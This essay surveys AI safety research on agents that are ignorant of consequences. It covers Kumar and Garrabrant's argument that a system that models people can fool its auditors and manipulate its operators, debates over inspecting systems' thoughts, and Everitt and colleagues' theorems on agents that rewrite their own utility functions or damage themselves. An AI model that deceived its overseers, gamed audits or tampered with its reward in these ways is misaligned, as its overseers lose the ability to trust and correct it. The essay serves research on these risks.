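# Ignorance of consequences as a barrier to both deliberate exploitation and deliberate avoidance of harm

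## What it means for an agent to have no model of a consequence

An agent is ignorant of a consequence when its actions cause an effect that its picture of the world leaves out. In decision theory, an agent is anything that selects actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, a chess program or a robot vacuum cleaner. This ignorance is common because every agent works from a simplified picture. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, are particularly interested in it because the people who build a machine have some control over what it knows. A machine that doesn't know about a route to harm can neither set out to use it nor take care to avoid it.

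### How a planning agent chooses

Both of those statements follow from the way a planning agent makes its choices. Such an agent has a set of actions open to it and a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict what those actions will lead to. It also has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number for how well that outcome serves the agent's goal. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the world model gives to it, adds up the products, and then takes the action with the highest total:

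expected utility of action *a* = sum over all outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, an invitation to the field for mathematicians, describes expected utility maximisation for agents that act over many steps and see only part of their surroundings. The agent picks a policy, which is a rule for choosing each action from everything it has seen so far. The expected utility is based on the agent's own probabilities, which may not match the world. Levine's example is a pizza drone with a friendly goal that will set the pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address.

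A causal channel is a path by which an agent's action changes something in the world. Driving to work moves the driver and also changes the air through the car's exhaust. If a driver's world model covers roads and arrival times but not exhaust, the outcomes in the expected utility sum describe only places and times. The driver therefore ranks the routes the same way and takes the same road whether exhaust is harmless, poisonous or beneficial. Adding a preference for clean air to the utility function doesn't change the ranking by itself, because the model still treats the air as the same whatever the driver does.

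An agent whose model leaves out a channel cannot deliberately exploit that channel, which would mean choosing an action because its predicted effect through the channel serves the agent's goal. It also cannot deliberately avoid harm through the channel, which would mean rejecting an action because of the harm the agent predicts through the channel. The effect still happens and may be large, but it is a side effect, meaning it played no part in the agent's reason for choosing the action.

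In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) give the example of a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. Local people start breeding cobras to collect it, some of the snakes escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. In their model, the cobra population is 1 if nothing is done, hunting lowers it by 1, and breeding raises it by 2. The Governor loses two points for each unit of cobras and one more for paying the bounty. His world model includes the hunting but not the breeding, so he expects −1 from the bounty and −2 from doing nothing. He offers the bounty and gets −5.

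His calculation doesn't include the size of the breeding effect, so changing that size could not have altered his choice. The omission also works against governors who aren't well-meaning. Suppose a second governor has the same world model but wants more cobras, gaining two points for each unit and still losing one for the payment.

| Action | Wants fewer cobras: predicted score | Wants fewer cobras: actual score | Wants more cobras: predicted score | Wants more cobras: actual score |
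|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the bounty | −1 | −5 | −1 | 3 |
| Do nothing | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a governor considering a bounty on cobras doesn't foresee that people will breed them to collect it. He will offer the bounty if he hates cobras and reject it if he likes them, because he expects it to reduce their number. With a complete model, he would have avoided the bounty in the first case and exploited it in the second.

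Real machines also miss useful ways of affecting their surroundings. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey of the unwanted effects of AI systems, describes self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for gulls standing in the road. The cars had no knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds into moving, so they waited. Engineers later added that knowledge.

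The analysis so far covers a single choice made with a fixed world model, but agents can learn. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, the Governor sees the extra cobras, an observation to which he had given probability zero, so he drops his old model and withdraws the bounty. He corrects his mistake only after the damage is done, and only because the action he chose happened to expose it. In their other example, a tribe prays every morning to make the sun rise. Its members never skip a morning, so they never see evidence against their belief.

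### Four conditions that go by the name of ignorance

People use the word "ignorant" for several states that lead to quite different behaviour. A tenant who practises the piano above a neighbour's flat can be in any of four such states.

An agent to whom it has never occurred that sound travels through floors is unaware, because her model of the world leaves out that causal channel altogether. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014), an introduction to the economic literature on the subject, describes this as a lack of conception, as opposed to a lack of information. Its example is a firm worth $100 a share. The owner knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off the price but has never thought of a possible innovation that would add $20. A prospective buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Each assigns no probability at all, not even a low one, to the event that only the other has thought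 of.

The usual mathematics of knowledge cannot express this distinction. It starts from one list of possible states of the world, and an agent knows whatever holds in every state it cannot rule out. Schipper sets out a short proof, due to Dekel and colleagues, that nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything. Suppose the tenant is unaware of the noise downstairs. Then she is presumably also unaware of her unawareness. Someone unaware of a fact does not know that she does not know it, so the tenant does not know that she does not know of her unawareness. But nobody can know that they are unaware of some specific thing, so "she does not know of her unawareness" is true in every state on the list. She must therefore know it, which is a contradiction. One repair, which Schipper credits to Heifetz and colleagues, is to give each agent its own smaller list, written in terms that leave out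 the event it is unaware of. A world model without the channel is a list of that kind.

The tenant may instead know that floors carry sound but not how well this floor does. She is then an uncertain agent, because her world model includes the channel but not its strength or direction. Unlike unawareness, uncertainty can change an agent's choice. If the Governor had given probability *p* to people breeding cobras, his expected score for the bounty would have been −1 − 4*p*. Ignoring anything he might hope to learn from trying it, he would have rejected the bounty once *p* exceeded one quarter. An uncertain agent can also see a reason to investigate, which the Governor did not because he was certain of his model.

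Some agents suspect that their model is incomplete without knowing where, which puts them between unaware and uncertain. Halpern and colleagues give such an agent an estimate of how likely each action is to produce a surprise and a single value for being surprised. An action's score is then a weighted average of the surprise value and the ordinary expected score. An agent that puts a low value on surprises will tend to avoid unfamiliar actions in general, but it cannot deliberately avoid a particular harm because it has none in mind.

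A third tenant knows exactly what the neighbour hears and keeps playing without considering it. She is an indifferent agent, one whose choices give no weight to what happens through the channel, whether or not it knows about those effects. Engineers can try to build indifference into an agent. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train an agent on only the part of its effect on reward that does not run through a protected part of the world, such as a user's preferences. They add that the agent may still affect the protected part systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a small simulated example in which an agent collects diamonds in a world where certain tiles hold the settings of its reward and a user can change those settings. If the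 agent's objective ignores how such a change would affect its later behaviour, the agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it keeps collecting diamonds.

An agent that is unaware of a consequence and one that is indifferent to it can make identical choices. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) note in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that an agent could have a world model that includes the effects of rewriting its own program and still optimise an objective that leaves them out. If somebody changed the objective so that the consequence mattered, the indifferent agent would already have the knowledge it needed to exploit the consequence or avoid harm from it, while the unaware agent would have to acquire that knowledge first.

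Last, the tenant may know that every note reaches the flat below but suppose that the neighbour enjoys it. She predicts the sound correctly but doesn't know that the neighbour minds. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the similar example of a robot that can see the scratch it left on a wall but has no information that scratches are unwelcome, so it does nothing to prevent the next one. Their survey also describes a self-driving car that drives through puddles at speed to save time, soaking people on the pavement. This tenant behaves like the indifferent one, but she would stop playing if the neighbour complained.

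Whether the tenant is indifferent or unaware depends on what the utility function measures. If it rewards the neighbour's contentment, the tenant is unaware, because the tenant's world model lacks the channel from the sound to the neighbour's mood. If it rewards only practice, the tenant is indifferent, because learning about the neighbour's mood changes nothing.

### Planning, trial and error, and selection

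The reasoning about missing effects holds for agents that consult a world model before they act, but many agents do not. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards, includes both kinds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the "model-free" kind as learning the best action for each situation directly from interaction with the environment, while the "model-based" kind also learns a model of how the environment responds and uses it to plan. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat actions that are followed by reward. It does not forecast how the reward will come about, so a reward can strengthen an action even when it arrives through a channel the learner has no model of.

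Animals appear to act both on predictions of consequences and from habit. A rat that learns to press a lever for sugar may later find, away from the lever, that the sugar makes it ill. If the rat is acting on a prediction about what the lever brings, it should press less. After very long training, rats keep pressing, which is a sign of habit. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control* models the two tendencies as separate controllers in one animal, where the one judged more accurate controls behaviour.

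Selection is different again, because it acts on whole designs. Natural selection, a market or an engineer running tests keeps the designs that did well and drops the others, and the surviving design need not contain a model of why it did well. A moth's wings can hide it from birds without the moth knowing anything about birds' eyesight. Levine's thermostat also works without such a model. It keeps a room warm by turning on the heater whenever the temperature drops, but if it were wired to an air conditioner instead, it would make a cold room colder.

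In practice the boundary between planners and the rest is blurred. Model-free systems have no explicit world model, yet some develop what look like internal representations of their surroundings, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites navigation agents with map-like structures in their networks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something stronger. They take an agent that can pursue many goals, each a chain of up to *n* sub-goals, and whose chance of success is never worse than a fraction 1 − δ of the best achievable. By offering it either-or goals and watching which it goes for, one can work out the probability *P* of any transition in its environment, with an error of at most

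√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition has even odds, its probability can be estimated to within about 0.11 from the behavior of an agent that handles chains of fifty sub-goals with δ = 0.1. Skill at long tasks therefore requires information about how the world responds to actions, whatever the training method.

The theorem shows that a policy contains a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain a model, since Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that acts perfectly whatever the transition probabilities are. The model's relative error can also be very large for rare transitions, so a competent agent may have no useful knowledge of an unlikely consequence.

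### Three views and four disputed questions

Writers on AI safety draw three different lessons from this ignorance. The first is that limited knowledge makes an agent safer. *Thoughts on Human Models*, for instance, urges more work on systems that do not model people, partly because a good model of people makes it easier to manipulate them. The second is that ignorance prevents avoidance as well as exploitation. Everitt and colleagues, for example, prove that an agent unaware of its power to alter itself may do so by accident. The third, from Farquhar and colleagues, is that the agent should keep its knowledge but lose the incentive to use it, at least for things that are easy to harm on purpose and hard to harm by accident. The disagreement depends on whether an agent can exploit a consequence it does not model, for example through trial and error; how much harm unintended effects do compared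 with intended ones; whether an agent can avoid harm it cannot predict; and whether the knowledge needed to recognise harm can be separated from the knowledge needed to cause it.

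## The case that limited knowledge makes an agent safer

The strongest case for keeping an agent ignorant concerns its knowledge of people. Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. An AGI with no model of people cannot plan to gain anything through what people believe, want or do.

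Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean any part of a system that represents what people want, approve of or think. A program that predicts whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome contains one. Most proposals for safe AGI rely on human models, because people cannot write down everything they value and it seems easier for the machine to learn it from their choices and comments. Kumar and Garrabrant give reasons for caution about this reliance, without calling it a mistake, and ask for more practical work on systems that don't use human models.

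### Auditing a system that can predict its auditors

Suppose engineers want an AGI they have built to design the mass transit system for a new city. They are confident enough in its safety to try it, but not certain. They first run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, on data about an invented city. Then they test it on stranger invented cities. Its designs look reasonable, and it supports them with arguments and measurements. The engineers now have to decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

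Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether engineers can trust a system's transit design depends on whether the system contains a human model. The engineers want the design to be good, but they can observe only whether it looks good to them. If the system models transit but not the engineers, a design that looks good probably looks that way because it is good. If the system can predict the engineers' approval, it can also win that approval with a design that suits their judgement but serves the city badly. The engineers should expect to be fooled when a convincing bad design is easier to produce than a good one.

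Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's designs are good and that nine in ten good designs pass inspection. If the system doesn't model people, perhaps two in ten bad designs also pass. Out of 100 designs, 45 good ones and 10 bad ones get through, so a design that passes is good about 82 per cent of the time. If the system does model people and has become skilled at making bad designs look good, eight in ten bad designs might pass. Then 45 good designs and 40 bad ones get through, so a design that passes is good about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent the engineers would have assumed without inspection.

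Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence between the system's output and the audit. They compare it to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject. The student's score then reflects an ability to pass tests rather than knowledge of the subject, and the higher it gets, the worse it measures that knowledge.

A system without a human model may well produce worse transit designs, but its engineers will find it easier to spot the bad ones. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that this advantage is partial. When the engineers see a strange design, they will reject it, adjust the system and run it again. Over many rounds they will tend to end up with a system whose flaws they don't notice, even if the system knows nothing about the engineers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that itself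 optimises for approval, because it acts less often. The engineers' selection still shapes what the agent does, although the agent neither models it nor plans for it.

### When the builders make a mistake

Engineers with a perfect theory of safe AGI could still make an error when they write the program. Kumar and Garrabrant want every slightly faulty version of the intended design to be safe too, since the engineers may build any of them by accident. A system's behaviour depends on what it knows, and an error changes how it uses that knowledge. If the system knows a lot about human preferences, the faulty behaviour may depend on those preferences in a way that nobody intended.

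The simplest example is a flipped sign. If a programmer types a minus instead of a plus in an agent's utility function, the agent picks the action that the correct program would rank last. If the function measures how well the world satisfies people's preferences, the faulty agent will look for whatever people most want to avoid, and its accurate model of them will help it find out what that is. If the function counts solved puzzles, the faulty agent merely avoids solving puzzles.

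Kumar and Garrabrant also consider an agent that its designers meant for a limited task but that ends up pursuing an objective without limit. Here too they would prefer an abstract objective such as puzzle solving. A puzzle solver could still do harm, since it might seize every computer it could reach to solve as many puzzles as possible. Kumar and Garrabrant claim only that the very worst outcomes become more likely when the system has information about people, because those outcomes depend on that information.

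An agent with correctly encoded human values creates a different risk, because somebody who wants something from it can threaten the people it cares about. This threat wouldn't work on an agent that cares only about puzzles.

The best-known part of Kumar and Garrabrant's argument concerns manipulation. A system might break into computers that its operators think are secure, hide what it is doing, or mislead the operators directly. All of these are easier for a system that can predict which mistakes the operators will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that models people and one that manipulates them would share most of their parts and differ mainly in how they use the model. A small change of objective could therefore turn an indifferent agent that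 models people into one that exploits them.

In a recorded conversation with the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah in February 2021, Garrabrant explained "close" differently, in terms of what an observer can detect. He said that with twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to look inside a superintelligent system and tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. He had no hope that they could tell whether a system was trying to manipulate a person or using its knowledge of that person legitimately. Inspectors might therefore be able to enforce a ban on all modelling of people, but not a ban on manipulation alone. He now considered this the strongest reason for avoiding human models, and said that the 2019 essay had left it out.

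This version is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that a system with a model of humans is likely to turn on people. It does require tools that can read a system's thoughts well enough to sort them by subject.

Kumar and Garrabrant give two further reasons, which apply mainly to very detailed models. A simulation of a person might be able to suffer, in which case running or deleting it could be wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "mind crime". Also, because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises the second risk only slightly.

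### Two designs that leave people out

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a training plan based on this idea, called "STEM AI". Engineers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which help show what a neural network is computing, to check that it models nothing else. The hope is that a system with no complex model of human behaviour would be much worse at deceiving its makers. Hubinger adds that modelling agents such as humans makes a system more likely to become an agent itself, so leaving humans out of the training could also make unwanted goals easier to prevent.

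Hubinger does not think ignorance would be enough. He expects the best possible solver of science problems to be dangerous, because more resources and less interference help with almost any aim, and seeking them would put the solver at odds with people. The plan works only if training never produces such a solver. The sandbox also has a gap, because a model that thinks only about scientific problems could solve one by building a second model that might think about people. To close the gap, engineers would have to stop the system from running any internal search for solutions, or make sure that every such search considers only immediate results.

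Hubinger thinks a science-only AI working on protein folding or nanotechnology could bring commercial gains as large as those from any other advanced AI, and could help to cure major illnesses. But it would be no use for research on aligning other AI systems with human aims, since its safety comes from never thinking about people. It could speed up technology in general, and so make dangerous AI easier to build without making that AI safer. Hubinger suggests using it to develop tools that might help indirectly with alignment, such as the emulation of whole brains on computers, but he doubts how much this would help.

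*AI and World Models* (2026) describes a related idea, an "Engineer AI" that can only create engineering devices, such as computer programs, each with a theory of how it works. It still needs a world model, because it must prove that each device is safe enough in the world. It also needs enough shared understanding to discuss the requirements with its user. An engineer who has to show that a bridge won't hurt anybody needs to know something about the people who will cross it. A science-only AI would have the same difficulty if its makers asked it to check its inventions for harm.

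Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a "behaviorist genie" on Arbital, an online reference work. The genie would be an AI that carries out the tasks people give it and understands material objects and technology very well, but models minds only in ways its designers had approved. The name refers to the school of psychologists who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. The genie would also have a limited model of its own mind, which should make self-improvement harder, and it would not model distant alien superintelligences, which might otherwise influence it.

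The Arbital entry gives two ways to build an AI that limits how it models minds. The first is an AI, possibly able to rewrite itself, that notices whenever a problem is about to involve modelling a mind and switches to an approved kind of model. It must recognise every attempt to model a person or anything people have partly affected, which on Earth covers a great deal, including traffic, prices, farmland and the internet. The second is an AI that runs on known algorithms and cannot improve itself, with human monitors who approve each new subject it takes up. This avoids the need for automatic detection, but the monitors could not keep up if the AI tried to open a new line of human modelling every second.

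Yudkowsky presents the genie as one of the few restrictions that would make an AI meaningfully safer and still leave it able to do something very important. He acknowledges that most other safety problems would still need solutions, and that the restriction rules out several obvious ways to teach the AI what people want. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, was more doubtful. In a comment on the proposal, he said he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine engineers who could nearly control an AI but lost control because it started to think about people. He thought such a failure would suggest a deeper fault, which would probably cause trouble in some other way. Garrabrant's point about inspection partly answers this objection, since even a design with a deep fault is better if people can see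 the fault before it causes trouble.

### Domain-specific systems in 2025 and 2026

The idea has since moved from research forums into company strategy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) set out the aims of a new team at Microsoft AI, which he leads. He worries about autonomous, self-improving systems that "know every aspect of our science and society", and says that nobody has a reassuring answer on how to control them. He proposes instead a series of superhuman systems for particular domains, which he says pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". His main example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system scored 85 per cent on difficult published cases and doctors scored about 20 per cent at most. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* reports that he accepts less capability in exchange for safety.

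Suleyman doesn't explain how narrowness makes AI safer, and he relies on limits to autonomy as well. His examples differ greatly in how much a system must know about people. A system that designs batteries could know almost as little about people as Hubinger's proposal demands. But Suleyman also promises everyone an AI companion that adapts to the user's life and pushes back when that is in the user's interest. It would need a detailed model of each user, which is the kind of knowledge that worries Kumar and Garrabrant most. A commentary from UTS (2026), an Australian university, sets his promise of restricted domains beside his forecast of AI with human-level performance on most professional tasks. A company could deliver both with many separate systems, but safety would then depend on keeping them separate.

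*Engineering the future*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre from Keep The Future Human, treats narrowness as one of several protections. Aguirre is most concerned about systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and wants society to refuse to build them. He lists AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, among the least troubling systems because it is very capable but narrow and easy to control. He concedes that narrowness may give such systems weaknesses in unusual cases.

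Other recent writers call narrow systems safer for reasons that have little to do with ignorance of consequences. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, with 37.5 million parameters, only on the analysis of how beams bend, and designed it to be incompetent at everything else. It predicts text in its field almost perfectly, and all of its outputs had a valid structure. They argue that a model trained only on verified physics is more reliable because it is less likely to give a confident wrong answer about beams. They also want it to recognise questions it can't answer, which takes extra engineering because limiting a model's knowledge doesn't by itself enable it to detect those limits. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, says the advantage of a narrow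 system is that its builders must specify a task, inspect the data and measure the errors, and that this work also lets outsiders audit it. Both arguments would hold for a narrow system that had a good deal of information about people, such as one that predicts who will commit another crime.

Limits on knowledge are also easy to confuse with limits on what a system may do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is a guide to writing safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It distinguishes a claim that a system cannot send commands to industrial equipment from claims that it cannot reach certain networks, can use only approved tools, or cannot "retrieve or deduce" information outside an approved body of knowledge. The last claim is much harder to support than the others because it covers deduction. An engineer can cut a network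 cable but cannot as easily stop a capable system from working out a fact that nobody gave it.

An agent's goals are also separate from its knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) divides agency into intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), the ability to act in the world, and the pursuit of goals. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world well but have no goals of its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests using such a system to estimate whether another AI's proposed action would break its safety rules, and to block the action if so. This is nearly the opposite of the ignorance proposal, because the system has to know about harms to guard against them well.

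The easiest way to tell these claims apart is to ask what change would remove the protection.

| What the designers limit | Example | What would remove the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An AI that learns only from science and engineering problems | The AI learns or works out how people behave |
| Skill | A small general language model | More training or computing power |
| Permissions | An AI that cannot send commands to equipment | Somebody connects it to the equipment |
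| Goals | Scientist AI | Training gives it aims of its own |

Many real systems have several of these limits at once. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, so it had some information about how people play Go but no other information about people. It also could do nothing except choose moves in a game. Its good safety record is therefore weak evidence that ignorance alone would protect anyone from a system with wider powers.

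### What Kumar and Garrabrant concede

Part of the difficulty with the proposal, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge, is that a system may not be very useful to people if it doesn't model them. Even if engineers had a superhuman system for proving theorems or building objects atom by atom, it isn't obvious how anybody would use it to make the world better. Giving a few people, or everybody, access to great power doesn't ensure that the results will match what people value.

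Proponents also concede that information about people is hard to keep out. The designer of a transit system must know something about where passengers want to go and how long they will wait. This weakens the proponents' own transit example, since an AGI with no human model would know nothing about the passengers it was designing for. Even an abstract puzzle carries traces of whoever wrote it, especially if the writer designed it to stand for a human problem. The realistic choice is how much a system knows about people.

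Specifying what the system should do is also difficult. When engineers write down an explicit objective, they usually leave out things they care about. One common remedy is to let the machine work out what its users meant, but nobody has a good way to do that without modelling the users. Impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world more than it needs to, don't rely on human models. However, Kumar and Garrabrant think these measures make most sense for agents that act in the real world, which are likely to need human models anyway. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform well at some tasks, such as replicating part of human thinking.

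Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should decide early whether human models are a good idea. If so, engineers should build very good ones, and if not, it is best to have none. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest favouring research that is less likely to produce human models by default. An AI that learns in a virtual world should learn far less about people than one that learns from human writing and video. Developers who work with human writing can instead try data filtering, which removes text on chosen topics before training.

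### Shah's objections and Garrabrant's replies

Shah agrees that modelling people brings a system closer to manipulating them, but he objects that ignorance sacrifices too much usefulness. In his argument, each bit of information about what people want halves the number of ways an AI might behave, so twenty bits reduce a million possible behaviours to about one. The most useful AI will be the one that gathers the most bits and interprets them correctly, but an AI with that much information about what people want already has a good model of people. An AI without such a model has fewer bits to work with, which limits how useful it can be.

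Shah also doubts that such an AI could help when it mattered. If its makers hold back from building the most useful systems, someone else may build them, so the research would help mainly if one group used its ignorant AI to gain enough power to stop everyone else. This would be a vast political undertaking, and the AI could not consider how society would respond to any step. People would have to devise the whole plan, with the AI supplying some powerful technology. Shah thinks this would be very hard, though he says he is relying only on intuition.

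Garrabrant had no detailed plan to offer in reply. He raised the possibility of using a physics AI to develop brain scanning or enormously powerful computers. These might make it possible to run a safer kind of AI, built directly from the reasoning of many copies of a person, without the approximations that current methods need. He called one version of this silly and admitted that he couldn't give a convincing account based on actual physics, though he could imagine laws of physics under which the plan would succeed. He concluded that whether a science-only AI could be enough depends on unsettled facts about physics and technology, and that nothing about intelligence itself rules it out.

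The sharpest disagreement was over oversight. Many safety proposals have people judge the steps of an AI's reasoning as well as its answers, so that training can correct bad reasoning before it does harm. But the AI also learns about people from their judgements. Shah at first thought that what an AI knows about people depends mostly on its task, but he came to accept that this kind of feedback matters too. He guessed that it might multiply a physics AI's information about people by ten, but add perhaps 1 per cent to a sales AI's, because sales already requires so much. Engineers who want to keep a physics AI ignorant of people must therefore give up much of their control over how it thinks. They can still reward correct results, but the AI may reach them by methods that nobody understands.

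Garrabrant accepted that an AI built without human models might reason in alien ways. He compared building one to running a long process of evolution to discover how to reason, with strange results. He thought an AI with human models posed a different kind of danger, because it might hold so much information about people that nobody could tell whether it was helping or manipulating them. He wasn't sure which danger was worse. No existing plan satisfied him, so he wanted researchers to work on both approaches, and far fewer were working on AI without human models.

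His preferred form of oversight is to watch the system and check that it isn't thinking about people, without teaching it how to think. This leaks less information into the system, but it doesn't remove the pressure he and Kumar described in 2019. If the engineers scrap every version that fails the check and train another, they may end up with a version whose thoughts about people they can't recognise.

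Shah's last worry was that a science-only AI might not stay safe as it became more intelligent. He thought it would be the safer choice if it were only somewhat more intelligent than people, because it could hardly betray them successfully without understanding them. With a far more intelligent system, he was much more afraid of the science-only version. If it had any goals, more resources would help it reach them, so it would have a reason to study the world outside its problems, and it might learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such a system forever. He was also unsure whether any system could solve very hard problems without reasoning about agents in general. A system that did reason about agents might act against whoever was running it without ever learning that they were human.

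Garrabrant's case requires that engineers can build a powerful AI for science without human models, that it would be safer, and that it would be enough to protect the world from more dangerous AI. He thought the chance of all three being true was high enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah thought each was somewhat less likely, and judged the usual approach, which uses human feedback, more than a hundred times as likely to work. He still favoured pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

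## The case that ignorance removes avoidance along with exploitation

Suppose two neighbouring farms draw water from the same underground source, and the owner of one is deciding how to irrigate. Moderate pumping earns her $10,000 and costs her neighbour nothing. Heavy pumping earns her $11,000 but lowers the water table, which costs the neighbour $20,000 in lost crops. She could also pump from a well at the boundary, where poorer soil means her crops earn only $8,000. This dries up the neighbour's well, and he loses $50,000. He then sells her some of his land cheaply, which is worth another $10,000 to her.

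An unaware farmer does not know that her pumping affects her neighbour's water. She values moderate pumping at 10, heavy pumping at 11 and pumping at the boundary at 8, so she pumps heavily. An informed farmer who cares only about her own income also counts the cheap land, which raises the value of pumping at the boundary to 18, so she pumps there. An informed farmer who counts the neighbour's loss in full values the three options at 10, −9 and −32, so she pumps moderately.

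| Pumping | Neighbour's loss | Unaware farmer's score | Informed, selfish farmer's score | Informed, considerate farmer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Heavy | 20 | **11** | 11 | −9 |
| At the boundary | 50 | 8 | **18** | −32 |

Ignorance leaves the neighbour 30 better off if the farmer is selfish and 20 worse off if she is considerate, so whether it helps him on average depends on how likely she is to be selfish. The argument for limited knowledge is based on the selfish farmer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar focus, attributing catastrophe to competent agents rather than incompetent ones. The opposing argument is based on the considerate farmer, who would avoid the harm if she knew about it.

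An informed farmer may leave the neighbour's water alone even if she gives his loss much less weight than her own. If she counts a fifth of his loss, her options score 10, 7 and 8, and she pumps moderately. If she counts only a tenth, they score 10, 9 and 13, and she dries up his well. Her choice changes at 16 per cent. The unaware farmer predicts no loss to her neighbour, so the weight she would give it doesn't affect her choice.

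An indifferent farmer knows all about the water but gives no weight to the neighbour's loss or the cheap land, so this farmer also compares 10, 11 and 8 and pumps heavily.

### Agents that can change themselves

Everitt and colleagues prove a formal version of this argument, but only for an agent's effects on itself. A robot with arms could plug itself into a computer terminal and edit its own program, and a Mars rover could damage its computer by driving into a rock. Either event would change how the machine behaves from then on.

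In their model, at each time step the agent acts and also selects the policy it will follow from the next step on, which may be its current one. It then receives an observation. Its utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies later scores by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. In a second version of the model, the agent instead selects its next utility function, which determines its next policy.

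The value of an action is the score the agent expects at this step plus γ times the value of everything that follows. Everitt and colleagues define three ways to calculate it:

hedonistic value = E[ *u*ₜ₊₁ + γ × *V*(π) ]

ignorant value = E[ *u*ₜ + γ × *V*(π) ]

realistic value = E[ *u*ₜ + γ × *V*(πₜ₊₁) ]

E is the expected value according to the agent's beliefs. The agent's current utility function gives the score *u*ₜ, and the utility function its action would install gives *u*ₜ₊₁. *V*(π) is the value of the rest of the future, calculated in the same way, if the agent's present policy chooses every later action, and *V*(πₜ₊₁) is the value if the newly installed policy chooses them.

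A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have at the time. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal and assumes it will keep acting as it does now. A realistic agent also judges by its present goal, but it predicts what its changed self would do.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent that leaves itself alone scores 0.5 at every step, which adds up to 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Along with its next move, it could damage its program so badly that it scores nothing afterwards. Or it could install a utility function that always returns 1. The new function would be satisfied with anything, so assume that the agent then earns nothing by its original standard. The three calculations give these values:

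| What the agent does to itself | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Damages its program | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Installs a utility function that always returns 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

Theorem 14 shows that, for the hedonistic agent, always installing the function that returns 1 is at least as good, by the hedonistic calculation, as any other policy. No step can score more than 1, so no future can be worth more than 1 / (1 − γ), and this policy reaches that maximum. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command to change its own utility function. Its designer wanted good chess, but the hedonistic agent, like the selfish farmer, uses the channel it knows about. After sending the command, it has no reason to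 play well. In the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and it could be hard to stop.

By Theorem 15, changing the policy that an ignorant agent installs does not change the value the agent calculates. The proof starts with a policy π that is the best available by the ignorant calculation. It then takes a second policy that is identical except that, at one moment, it makes the same move but installs a different successor, which could be any policy.

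1. Both policies make the same move in the world at that moment. The agent's beliefs about what it will observe depend on its moves and past observations, and past changes to itself play no part in them. It therefore expects the same observations in both cases.
2. The utility function also takes no account of those changes, so this step gets the same score in both cases.
3. For every later step, the ignorant calculation assumes that the original policy is still in charge, even though the successor will really be choosing. The two original policies agree about everything after this moment, so the agent predicts the same future in both cases.
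4. The value is the score for this step plus γ times the value of the future. Both parts are equal, so the two values are equal.

The second policy is therefore also among the best, however harmful its successor is. The agent might replace itself with a program that works badly, or damage its own circuits, and calculate that it has lost nothing. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal ignorant agent can perform arbitrarily badly in reality.

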